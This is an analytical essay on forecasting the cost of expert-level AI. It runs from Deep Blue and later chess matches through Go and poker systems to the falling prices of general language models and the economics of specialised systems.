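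The timetable was harder to believe, because Deep Blue's first chip had taken three years to design and Hsu was now allowing less than two for a new chip, a new company and a match. In October 1999, a week after leaving IBM, he gave a talk at Microsoft. Gasch (1999) reported in *Dr. Hsu @ Microsoft*, a post to a computer chess forum, that Hsu had not started work on the new machine and was now aiming for a match in 2001 or 2002. Hsu put his chance of winning at better than 50%. The earliest date for the match had slipped by at least a year since he published the forecast about half a year before.

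The match never took place. In January 2000 The Week in Chess reported an open letter from Hsu saying that Kasparov no longer wanted a rematch. The chess columnist Quah Seng Sun summarised the letter later that month in *Awaiting foreign flavours* (2000). Hsu had spent what he called a small personal fortune on the rights to the chess chip, officially to sell it but really to answer Kasparov's public challenges. He wrote to Kasparov's agent, who immediately ruled out playing for the world title and eventually replied that Kasparov didn't want to be involved in any way. Hsu thought no sponsor would believe after that that a match would happen.

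Hsu also gave up on the consumer chip. He considered the existing design commercially unviable, so he would have had to make a new one, and without a match he couldn't find the energy. He said a new chess chip might still appear as a by-product if he designed one for shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. By 2005 he was working on mobile computing at Microsoft.

Hsu's forecast was therefore never properly tested. The projected speeds look reasonable, and nothing in the record suggests that the chip was impossible. But Hsu did not account for whether anyone would pay to design it once the champion had lost. His forecast of 1990 had also been five years too early, because building the machine took longer than planned. The date for a specialised chip depends on a sponsor and a design schedule as much as on the technology, and the price-performance of computers is little help in predicting either.

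### The matches after 1997

Ordinary computers meanwhile went on playing the world's best. The scores below list the machine first.

| Year | Machine | Hardware | Positions per second | Opponent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Deep Blue | 30 processors and 480 chess chips | 200 million | Kasparov | 3½–2½ |
| 2002 | Deep Fritz | Eight Pentium III processors | 3 to 6 million | Kramnik | 4–4 |
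| 2003 | Deep Junior | Server with a peak of 15,000 MIPS | No figure | Kasparov | 3–3 |
| 2005 | Hydra | Computer cluster with programmable chips | No figure | Michael Adams | 5½–½ |
| 2006 | Deep Fritz | One server | 9.5 million | Kramnik | 4–2 |
| 2008 | Pocket Fritz 3 | Pocket computer | No figure | Tournament field | 8 out of 10 |
| 2009 | Pocket Fritz 4 | Phone with a 528 MHz processor | No figure | Tournament field | 9½ out of 10 |

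Accounts differ on the speed of the 2002 hardware. ChessBase gives eight processors at 900 MHz and about three million positions per second. Ajedrecista, in *Is there any official information about that on the Internet*, found pages from the time that mention six million. According to a post in *Which CPUs was used against Kramnik in 2002*, Mathias Feist, who installed the program for the match, saw 3.5 million. The true speed was probably nearer three million than six, because a speed observed on the machine is better evidence than a promotional figure.

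That match could easily have ended differently. Kramnik recalls in his foreword to *Man Versus Machine* by Müller and Schaeffer (2018) that he won two of the first four games and drew the others, then blundered a piece in the fifth and lost the sixth after sacrificing material. Kasparov's match with Deep Junior, which began in New York in January 2003, also ended in a draw. FIDE's *Kasparov vs Deep Junior* lists it as an official man-versus-machine world championship.

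Hydra went back to special hardware, using programmable chips. In *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu* (Spicer, 2005), Hsu said he would now start with such chips himself. He had tested Deep Blue's design in software simulations that ran a thousand to a million times slower than the real chip. A programmable chip would be at most 10 to 100 times slower, so a designer would find mistakes much sooner. Hydra's match against Adams was the most one-sided in the table, but Adams, though one of the strongest grandmasters in the world, wasn't the champion.

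The drawn matches persuaded some observers that chess programs had stalled. The statistician Jeff Sonas argued that the 200 best players were keeping pace with the latest programs, and saw no sign of computers taking over. Months before Kramnik lost to Deep Fritz, the programmer Jeff Atwood quoted Sonas approvingly in Coding Horror's *Chess* and added that faster hardware and better algorithms were unlikely to bring meaningful further gains.

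Sonas extrapolated from too few games. Going from an even score in 2002 to 4–2 in 2006 is a gain of 120 rating points, or 30 a year. Nobody could have detected a trend that small in a few matches of four to eight games. Data on the programs' speed and strength would have been much better for forecasting, because programs play each other thousands of times.

The phone results also need care, because they show that a phone could beat grandmasters but don't establish that it could have beaten the world champion in a match. HIARCS's *Mercosur Cup 2009*, published by the maker of the program inside Pocket Fritz, puts the program's performance at 2938 and notes that this is higher than Kasparov's best rating. A score of 95% corresponds to a lead of about 510 points, so the average opponent was rated around 2430. The program played only ten games, and a single loss in place of a win would have lowered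 its figure to about 2730. A year earlier, the previous version won the same kind of tournament with six wins and four draws, and SonofPearl's *Pocket Fritz 3 Wins 'Human' Chess Tourney* gives that version's estimated rating as 2550.

### Did PCs catch up, or need less?

The fastest hardware forecast from 1997 predicted that PCs would match Deep Blue between 2006 and 2008, and a server running a commercial program beat the champion in December 2006. The forecast got the date about right even though it assumed computers would reach Deep Blue's speed by then, which they hadn't.

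A screen photographed during the 2006 match showed Deep Fritz searching 9.46 million positions per second, according to ChessBase's *Thirty years! Happy Birthday Fritz (6.1)*. That is a twenty-first of Deep Blue's typical speed and a thirteenth of its average speed in the 1997 match. Atwood's new home PC, which had an Intel Core 2 Duo processor released in 2006, searched only 4.45 million positions per second. If PC speed had doubled every year since 1997, Atwood's PC would have searched 90 to 220 million.

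Atwood's PC was 13 to 32 times as fast as the PC programs of 1997, which implies a doubling time of 1.9 to 2.5 years. Hyatt's Crafty improved faster, doubling its speed about every 1.4 years, but in 2010 it still searched only 30 million positions per second. Thoresen, in *Deep Fritz vs Deep Junior match*, quotes 13 to 14 million for Deep Fritz on eight cores and 24 million for Deep Junior on sixteen. All of these speeds are well below Deep Blue's, and differences in how programs count positions are too small to account for the gap.

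So the PCs won because they needed less speed, and the same photographed screen suggests why. Deep Fritz had searched 18 plies in 28 seconds, which at its speed takes about 265 million positions. Deep Blue examined close to 40 billion positions per move and searched about 12 plies, not counting its extensions along forcing lines. Deep Fritz therefore looked six plies further with about 150 times fewer positions. This comparison somewhat overstates Deep Fritz's advantage, because the screen showed an endgame with an obvious recapture and because a ply is worth less when a program skips many moves. Still, most of the 150-fold difference must come from spending less time on bad moves.

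Atwood quotes a January 2006 article that makes the same point about a computer called Deep Blitz. Matching Deep Blue's speed would have taken 24 such machines, each with two dual-core processors. But according to the article, one might already play as well as Deep Blue, because its program concentrated on the strongest lines of play.

Kramnik had come to suspect this several years earlier. While preparing for his first match, planned for 2001, he went through the six games between Kasparov and Deep Blue with Fritz on his laptop. Where a move depended on deep calculation, Fritz chose the same one as Deep Blue nine times out of ten. Where it depended on judgement, Fritz usually chose a slightly better one. This shocked Kramnik, who had expected Deep Blue to be much stronger. This is one player's impression of six games, and he may have let the laptop think for longer than a match would allow.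 He also believed that Kasparov had been the stronger player in 1997 and had lost his nerve. But if he was roughly right about Fritz, the gap between Deep Blue and an ordinary computer had mostly closed within four or five years. Hardware trends alone would have closed less than half of it in that time.

Hsu expressed a similar view in the 2005 interview with Spicer. He said that Deep Blue's speed was still hard to reproduce on an ordinary computer because its evaluation function took so much computing. But he had watched people struggle against programs that knew less about chess and simply searched deeply, and he thought that beating Kasparov might not require anything as complicated as Deep Blue. He also said that all of Deep Blue would by then fit on one chip, and imagined a plug-in card that would let a pocket computer beat Kasparov. Four years later, Pocket Fritz won its tournament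 on a phone without such a card. A desktop Pentium III with about the same clock speed as the phone runs Stockfish 8 at 127,000 positions per second. If the phone was no faster than that, it had less than a thousandth of Deep Blue's speed.

The 1997 forecast changes when it includes software. The calculation starts from the same gap of 9.2 to 10.5 doublings and assumes that PC speed doubles every two years, which is close to the rate Atwood's PC suggests.

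| Computing power needed halves every | Crossing date |
|---|---|
| Never | 2015 to 2018 |
| 3.7 years | 2009 to 2011 |
| 2 years | 2006 to 2008 |
| 1.1 years | 2004 to 2005 |

The 3.7 and 1.1 years are the slowest and fastest rates from the chess experiments, and the actual date, 2006, is well inside the range they give. If software and hardware each halve the cost every two years, the forecast dates are exactly the same as for hardware that doubles every year with no software progress, because the cost halves annually in both cases. The two forecasts differ only in the speed they predict for the machine that beat Kramnik, so it makes sense to compare the predicted speed with the real one before crediting a forecast of this kind for getting the date right.

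The software rates in that table come from experiments run years after 1997, so forecasters in 1997 didn't have them. A careful forecaster could still have noticed that programs were improving on fixed hardware, and treated 2015 to 2018 as the late end of the range.

The definition of "cheap" is also imprecise. The 2006 machine was a server, and Kramnik's opponent in 2002 had eight processors. For an ordinary PC, the best evidence is the Swedish rating list, on which a program first passed Kasparov's highest rating in 2006, but that list is based on games between computers. Kramnik recalls that beating a top program was still just possible in 2006 and that people had no chance by about 2010. A range of 2006 to 2010 seems fair for the PC.

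### What IBM's early spending bought

Deep Blue beat the world chess champion nine and a half years before a commercial server did. If the press figure of $5 million for the project is right, IBM paid a little over $500,000 for each year of that lead. If only hardware had improved, with PC speed doubling every two years, the lead would have been 18 to 21 years. Better software for ordinary computers cut it by about half.

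IBM mainly got attention for its money. According to Hsu's slides, the 1997 match brought 78 million hits to its website and 5 to 7 billion impressions, or occasions when somebody saw or heard about it. At a cost of $5 million, that is 70 cents to a dollar per thousand impressions. The slides don't include the method for counting impressions. Hsu also mentions that IBM's share price rose the day after the match, but a one-day rise is no evidence that the match caused it.

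The money did much less to make expert-level chess cheap. IBM never sold the machine, Hsu never finished a successor to the chip, and the programs that beat Kramnik and won in Buenos Aires ran on processors that chipmakers had developed for other customers. Hsu told Spicer that the general design suits other specialised problems, since it is an ordinary computer with special processors for the core of the calculation, but that the chip itself can only play chess. A buyer who only wanted expert-level chess could have waited until 2006 and bought a server and a copy of Deep Fritz.

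## Forecasting systems that learn: Go, poker and present-day general models

Programmers wrote most of Deep Blue's and Deep Fritz's chess knowledge by hand, so a cost forecast for chess only had to count the computing used during a game. A system that learns needs computing twice. Its makers spend a large amount once, on training, and its users spend a much smaller amount each time they run it. Training cost works like the design cost of a chip:

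cost per use = training cost / number of uses + running cost

A trained network costs almost nothing to copy, so it can be used an enormous number of times. Training a system and running it can also become affordable at different times, because a system that only a large company can afford to train may run on an ordinary PC from the day it is finished. To some extent, training and running costs can be traded against each other, since a better-trained network needs less search to find a good move.

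### The exchange rate between training and running

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured this exchange on Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. Hex has simple rules, and changing the board size adjusts its difficulty.

Jones used AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns entirely by playing against itself. A neural network suggests moves for a position and estimates who will win. A tree search guided by the network then finds better moves than the network would choose alone, and the network learns from these games. Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved 2,800 snapshots during training, and rated the snapshots by playing them against each other. The best matched MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. Each network trained on a single graphics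 card, and all the training took about 500 hours in total.

Between random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training computing power added about 500 rating points. A player with twice its opponent's computing power therefore leads by about 150 points and wins roughly two games in three. Jones notes that the same odds come from a toy game in which each player draws random numbers in proportion to its computing power, and the highest number wins. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that other researchers found similar straight-line trends in Connect Four and Pentago.

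Each step up in board size multiplied the computing needed for perfect play by seven. Results from small boards predicted those from larger ones well, and the predictions improved as Jones included more board sizes. Perfect play on the 9×9 board took just under three hours of training on one card. If the trend continues, an 11×11 board would take six days and a 13×13 board 300 days. A forecaster can therefore estimate the computing a large task needs from smaller versions of it, but few tasks come in a range of sizes like this.

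To measure how much training could replace computing during play, Jones let trained networks search between 1 and 512 positions per move. Each tenfold increase in training computing cut the computing needed during play for the same strength by a factor of about 15, until the network was choosing moves without any search. He had expected that improving play would take much less additional computing during play than during training. His explanation is that search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

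Suppose a system costs $10,000 to train and $1.50 per use. At Jones's rate, each tenfold increase in training cuts the running cost 15-fold, so spending $100,000 on training would reduce the cost per use to 10 cents. The extra $90,000 pays for itself after about 64,000 uses, so a maker who expects fewer should train less and search more. In general, this rate means that the cost per use varies as the training cost to the power −1.18. The total cost is lowest when the maker spends 1.18 times as much on training as all the users together spend on running the system, which makes training 54% of the total.

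According to *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), one of Jones's networks uses about 4.12 million FLOP to search a position, so choosing a move by searching 64 positions takes about 264 million FLOP. Jones's largest training budget on the 9×9 board was about 10^17 FLOP, enough to choose about 380 million such moves.

Outside board games, using more computing as a model runs can't always replace training. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* says that when a language model can already solve a task this way, doing so often seems more efficient than further reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. But some tasks were beyond earlier models however long they ran, and became possible only after more training. A forecaster has to budget for training on those tasks.

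### Hsu's forecast for Go

Ten years after Deep Blue's victory, Hsu wrote in *Cracking Go* (IEEE Spectrum, 2007) that the same brute-force method could produce a Go machine of world-champion strength within ten years. At the time, the best Go programs couldn't beat good human players.

Hsu wanted the machine to search 12 plies, as Deep Blue had. A Go player has at least 200 possible moves per turn on average, so the tree of positions grows much faster than in chess. To limit this growth, he combined alpha-beta pruning with null-move pruning, in which the program checks whether its position would still be good if it skipped a turn, and stops searching that line if so. Together, the two methods reduce the growth per ply to about the fourth root of the number of moves, or 3.8 for 200 moves, compared with six for chess with alpha-beta alone. A machine no faster than Deep Blue could therefore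 search 12 plies of Go.

Judging the final positions was harder, because a Go program has to determine which stones the opponent could capture, not just count them. Hsu estimated that this would take a further search of 1,000 to 1,000,000 positions for each position at the end of the tree, so the machine might have to be a million times as fast as Deep Blue.

Hsu expected this speed to come from three gains of about 100 times each. One chip made with the newest manufacturing process could be more than 100 times as fast as all of Deep Blue, using 480 such chips would add another factor of 100, and ten years of Moore's law would add a third factor of 100. Together, these gains would give more than 100 trillion positions per second. Drawing on his experience with Deep Blue, Hsu counted 480 chips as only 100 times as fast as one, an efficiency of 21%. His gut feeling was that a trillion positions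 per second would be enough, and that programmable chips could then do the job more cheaply.

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by 4 to 1. This was within the ten years Hsu had forecast, but Scientific American reported that many people had expected it to take at least another ten. It quoted the Go programmer David Fotland, who called the leap "completely unexpected and unprecedented". Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* contrasts AlphaGo's sudden rise with Deep Blue's challenge, which followed ten years of engineering and was widely expected.

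Hsu predicted the date correctly but overestimated how many positions per second the machine would need to search. DeepMind reported that in an earlier match, against the European champion Fan Hui, AlphaGo had evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue. This implies a rate of at most about 200,000 per second, or a five-millionth of Hsu's lower figure.

AlphaGo needed to search so few positions because it had learned to judge them. According to Google's *AlphaGo* (2016), its move-choosing network could beat the best existing Go programs without any search, although those programs built enormous search trees. A second network estimated the winner from any position, which people had believed impossible. Its estimates replaced the extra search for which Hsu had allowed up to a million positions.

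A forecaster couldn't have predicted this from the speed of earlier programs. Communications of the ACM judged brute-force search far too slow for Go. It considered Monte Carlo tree search, which builds its tree from random samples of play, the most promising method, and one that could give experienced players a decent game on the full board. According to MIT Technology Review's *How Facebook's AI Researchers Built a Game-Changing Go Engine*, search programs examined about 16,000 positions per second, while Facebook's network took 0.2 seconds to choose a move. A search program could examine about 3,200 positions in that time. Positions per second is therefore a poor way to compare the two kinds of program, and a rating curve for one is little help in predicting the cost of the other.

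### What it cost to train a Go champion

Learning moved much of the computation from playing to training. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 version, learned without human games. After three days of training, it beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0. It played on one machine with four of Google's TPU chips, whereas the older version had used 48.

Training needed far more hardware than the four-TPU machine used in the match. In those three days AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself, at about 0.4 seconds per move. At 200 moves per game, that is about 390 million seconds of play, so about 1,500 machines must have been playing at once. If each machine also had four TPUs, the total was about 6,000 chips. This is only an estimate, but it shows that the match machine would be a misleading guide to what the system cost.

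Other groups then repeated the work.

| System | Training hardware | Duration | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | About 6,000 TPUs (estimate) | 3 days | A twelfth of the earlier version's chips during play |
| Leela Zero (from 2017) | Volunteers' computers | Years | None claimed |
| ELF OpenGo (2018) | 2,000 GPUs | About two weeks | None claimed |
| KataGo (2019) | Fewer than 30 GPUs | 19 days | About 50 times less computing than comparable methods |

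Gian-Carlo Pascutto, who created Leela Zero, said that repeating AlphaGo Zero's training would take about 1,700 years on ordinary hardware, so he asked volunteers to share the work. Facebook had enough hardware to train ELF OpenGo on its own. David Wu reported that his program KataGo overtook ELF's final network after 19 days of training.

Two weeks on 2,000 GPUs is 28,000 GPU-days, and 19 days on 30 GPUs is 570, which agrees with Wu's claim of a 50-fold saving. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour for each GPU, the cost fell from $1.3 million to $27,000 in about a year. Epoch found that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips grows by 49% a year. At that rate, cheaper hardware alone would have taken almost ten years to reduce the cost this much.

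Some of KataGo's improvements work only for Go, and Wu already knew that the method would succeed. His 50-fold saving was also a single improvement, so projecting it forward as an annual rate would be a mistake. But it shows that the first champion-level system can take far more computing power to train than the next one needs.

### Poker with a supercomputer and with one server

Poker went through a similar change in two years. In January 2017 Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four professionals at no-limit Texas hold'em over 120,000 hands. It used about 15 million core-hours (a core-hour is one processor core running for one hour) on a supercomputer to develop its strategy, and ran on 1,400 cores during play. Pluribus, which the same researchers developed with Facebook, beat professionals in 2019. It trained for 12,400 core-hours, or eight days on one 64-core server,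 and ran on 28 cores during play.

The Pluribus team estimated that training the program would cost $144 at the cheapest cloud rates. At the same price per core-hour, Libratus would have cost about $175,000, or 1,200 times as much.

Libratus and Pluribus played different forms of poker, though. Libratus played one opponent at a time, and in a two-player game a program can aim for a balanced strategy that won't lose on average whatever the opponent does. Pluribus played at tables of six, where no strategy offers that guarantee, so its makers judged it only by whether it won. The saving is more impressive because six-player poker is the larger game, but it doesn't measure how much cheaper one fixed task became.

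The saving came partly from looking only a few moves ahead during play instead of to the end of the hand. Libratus's makers had used the same idea in 2018 in Modicum, a two-player program that beat two earlier leading programs while running on a four-core processor with 16 gigabytes of memory, although it didn't play Libratus. So the method also saves a lot in the two-player game, even if the factor of 1,200 doesn't apply there.

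### The falling price of general models

For many tasks, a buyer who wants expert-level work no longer needs a specialised system, because a general language model can do the work and its maker has already paid for the training. The buyer pays for each token (a word or part of a word) that the model reads or writes, so a task costs the price per token times the number of tokens used.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, combined archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with records of how many tokens each model had used on three benchmarks. GPQA Diamond has difficult science questions, AIME has competition mathematics, and SWE-bench Verified has software problems. For each benchmark they fitted

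log(cost) = a + b × logit(score) + c × time

where logit(score) is the logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones. The coefficient c shows how fast the cost changes when the score stays the same. The table gives results for models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in cost | 90% interval | Open-weight models only |
|---|---|---|---|
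| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 4.6-fold |
| AIME | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 4.7-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 | No figure |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise this as a five- to tenfold fall each year, though the interval for software is wide enough to include no fall.

They used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to separate the causes of the fall in price. Many companies can offer the same open model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. On both benchmarks with enough data, open models became a little under five times cheaper each year. Hardware became 30% cheaper a year, which accounts for a factor of 1.4. That leaves a factor of about three a year for better algorithms, which here include better training data.

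They attribute the rest of the fall to competition squeezing the profits on closed models. This is the least certain part of the split, because dividing the rate for all models by the rate for open ones gives only 1.2 on GPQA Diamond but 2.5 on AIME. Competition can't keep lowering prices once the profits are gone, and the hardware part of the fall reversed for many buyers during the 2026 shortage, after the period the data cover.

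The cost of getting the best available score, by contrast, rose by a factor of three to 18 a year. Gundlach and colleagues explain how both trends can occur together. If the price of a given amount of work falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much work, the record score becomes ten times as expensive. When the researchers held cost constant, scores on GPQA Diamond rose only about half as fast.

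A forecaster therefore has to decide whether the task needs a fixed level of skill or the best available. Beating a human expert takes a fixed level of skill, so the downward trend in cost applies once some model has reached it. How fast the cost falls depends on that level. On GPQA Diamond, costs fell 31-fold a year in the highest range of scores but only 1.7-fold a year in the lowest.

### Thirteen times a year, or 40%?

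In *The plunging price of thought*, written for Epoch AI, Emberson and Roodman (2026) found an even faster fall in cost. They tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, call this six times as fast as the fall in the price of computing. They are evidently comparing logarithms, since computing that improves by 53% a year would take six years to become 13 times cheaper.

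Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, repeats their most striking example. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. In mid-2026 GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well for $0.0004 a question, roughly 725 times less. The price in this example fell about 80-fold a year, much faster than the average it is meant to illustrate.

The fall in cost also slows. According to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, neredeyse tarihteki tüm teknolojilerden daha hızlı ucuzluyor*, the study found costs falling 66% a quarter at first but only 32% a quarter two years later, a change from 75-fold a year to less than fivefold. On some benchmarks the cost also stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* adds that the data begin in 2023 and that Epoch extrapolated the earlier part of its five-year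 curve. A task that costs $100 now would fall to $1 in 1.8 years at the average rate and in three years at the later, slower rate.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, reached a much lower figure by measuring something different, the change in the typical list price per token for a model of constant capability. He estimated each model's capability from many benchmarks. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of 10 to 59%. Two months accounted for half of the fall, and there was no fall in the first seven months of 2026.

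The August 2026 version of Zhu's paper also made a claim about the price per completed task, which matters more to a buyer. He withdrew the claim in November because he couldn't tell from the data whether that price had risen or fallen. He had only one measurement of the tokens each model used per task, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to all the earlier months. His data also covered only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch's lowest costs, so they can't be used to test Epoch's result.

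The estimates differ mostly because they assume different buyers. Zhu's index tracks prices across the whole market, which suits a statistical agency. Emberson and Roodman assume a buyer with one fixed task who can switch to whichever model does it most cheaply. But the choice of buyer doesn't explain the whole difference, because even the cheapest listings in Zhu's data, for models above two levels of capability, became only 1.6 to 2.3 times cheaper a year. The rest may come from newer models needing fewer tokens, which a price per token doesn't capture.

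Benchmark scores could also make the fall look too fast. Zhu tested nine of the benchmarks that link older and newer models, and six showed a pattern consistent with models having seen the questions in training. A small, cheap model that has learned a benchmark's answers will score as well as an older model without being as capable. Chess forecasts are less prone to this error because a program can't win a match by remembering the answers.

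### One puzzle test, from $3,000 to 52 cents

The history of one test, ARC-AGI-1, shows how much the starting point matters. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. François Chollet designed the test to be easy for people and hard for machines.

| Date | Model | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3 preview, smaller setting | 75.7% | About $20 |
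| December 2024 | o3 preview, larger setting | 87.5% | About $3,000 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| Early 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | $0.52 |

Gundlach and colleagues quote the $3,000 estimate. ARC Prize, which runs the test, later raised its own estimate to about $4,500. Measured from $3,000, the cost fell almost 6,000-fold in little more than a year, while the score rose by ten points.

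But the larger setting used 172 times as much computing as the smaller one to gain 12 points. OpenAI was demonstrating what its model could do and had as little reason to economise as IBM had in 1997. Measured from the $20 setting, the cost fell about 40-fold, although the score also rose by 22 points. A forecaster who started from $3,000 for the task and applied the tenfold annual fall from Gundlach and colleagues would have expected the price to take nearly four years to reach 52 cents.

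Chollet wrote in 2024 that people would solve these puzzles for about $5 each. At its smaller setting, the model therefore cost four times as much as a person, and at its larger setting it cost 600 times as much. By early 2026 it cost about a tenth as much as a person.

### Comparing the price with an expert's pay

An expert's pay also sets the cost an AI system must beat on other tasks. If an expert earns $60 an hour and takes ten minutes to answer a science question, the answer costs $10. In January 2025, o3 was already far cheaper, at 30 cents a question. The 725-fold fall in price that followed made AI more useful to people with very many questions.

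Longer tasks use many more tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that forecasts of the length of tasks AI agents can complete leave out their cost. Over seven years, models grew 4,000-fold in size and generated about 100,000 times as many tokens per task. If every token used the whole model, the computation per task would have grown 400-million-fold, while the tasks grew only from seconds of human work to hours.

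Redwood Research replies that costs have risen because the tasks are longer, and that cost relative to human labour hasn't gone up. It estimates that frontier models cost about 3% as much as a person on tasks long enough that the models succeed half the time. Both views can be right, because the earliest models cost almost nothing to run but could do almost no useful work. The 3% figure is more relevant to someone deciding now whether to use a model.

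However, the 3% figure is the cost of one attempt, and half of the attempts fail. Suppose a job costs $100 when an expert does it and $3 each time the model attempts it. If a test immediately exposes failures and each retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt, a finished job costs $6 on average. If an expert has to spend $25 of time checking each attempt, the average is $56. If the expert checks one attempt and does the job when the model fails, the average is $78, of which $3 goes to the model. In that last case, making the model free would save less than 4%, while making it more reliable could save much more.

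### When a specialised system is still worth building

The falling price of general models makes it harder to recover the cost of a specialised one. Suppose a company spends M dollars a year on a general model at today's prices, and that the price of its task falls by a factor of k each year. All its future spending on that task then adds up to M / ln k. This is the most that a specialised system could ever save, even if it cost nothing to run. For a company that spends $100,000 a year, the limits are:

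| Fall in the general model's price | Specialised system ready now | Ready in six months |
|---|---|---|
| 13-fold a year (Epoch) | $39,000 | $11,000 |
| 5-fold a year (Gundlach and colleagues, lower end) | $62,000 | $28,000 |
| 40% a year (Zhu) | $196,000 | $152,000 |

At Epoch's rate, a system that takes six months to build has to cost less than about six weeks of the company's current spending. Chip designers faced a milder version of this problem when ordinary processors were improving quickly.

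The limit rises with the amount of use. A company with a thousand times as much work can spend a thousand times as much on a specialised system. The limit also rises if the task needs the best available performance, because the price of that performance has been going up. A specialised system may also be the only choice if answers are needed within milliseconds or no general model is good enough.

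A specialised system can continue to need far less computing than a general model for tasks that have an efficient program. Stockfish 8 needs to search about 83,000 positions to find a move at Kasparov's level, which takes roughly 4 billion instructions on a 1990s Pentium. A language model does about two operations per token for each parameter it uses, so one that uses 10 billion parameters does 20 billion operations per token, which can be more computing than Stockfish needs for the whole move. Stockfish is also free and plays better chess, so there is little reason to pay a general model for moves.

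General models also make specialised systems cheaper to build, as the $37 SAT solvers showed. Even if prices fell at Epoch's rate, a company that was spending about $100 a year on the task could recover the $37, provided the new program cost almost nothing to run.
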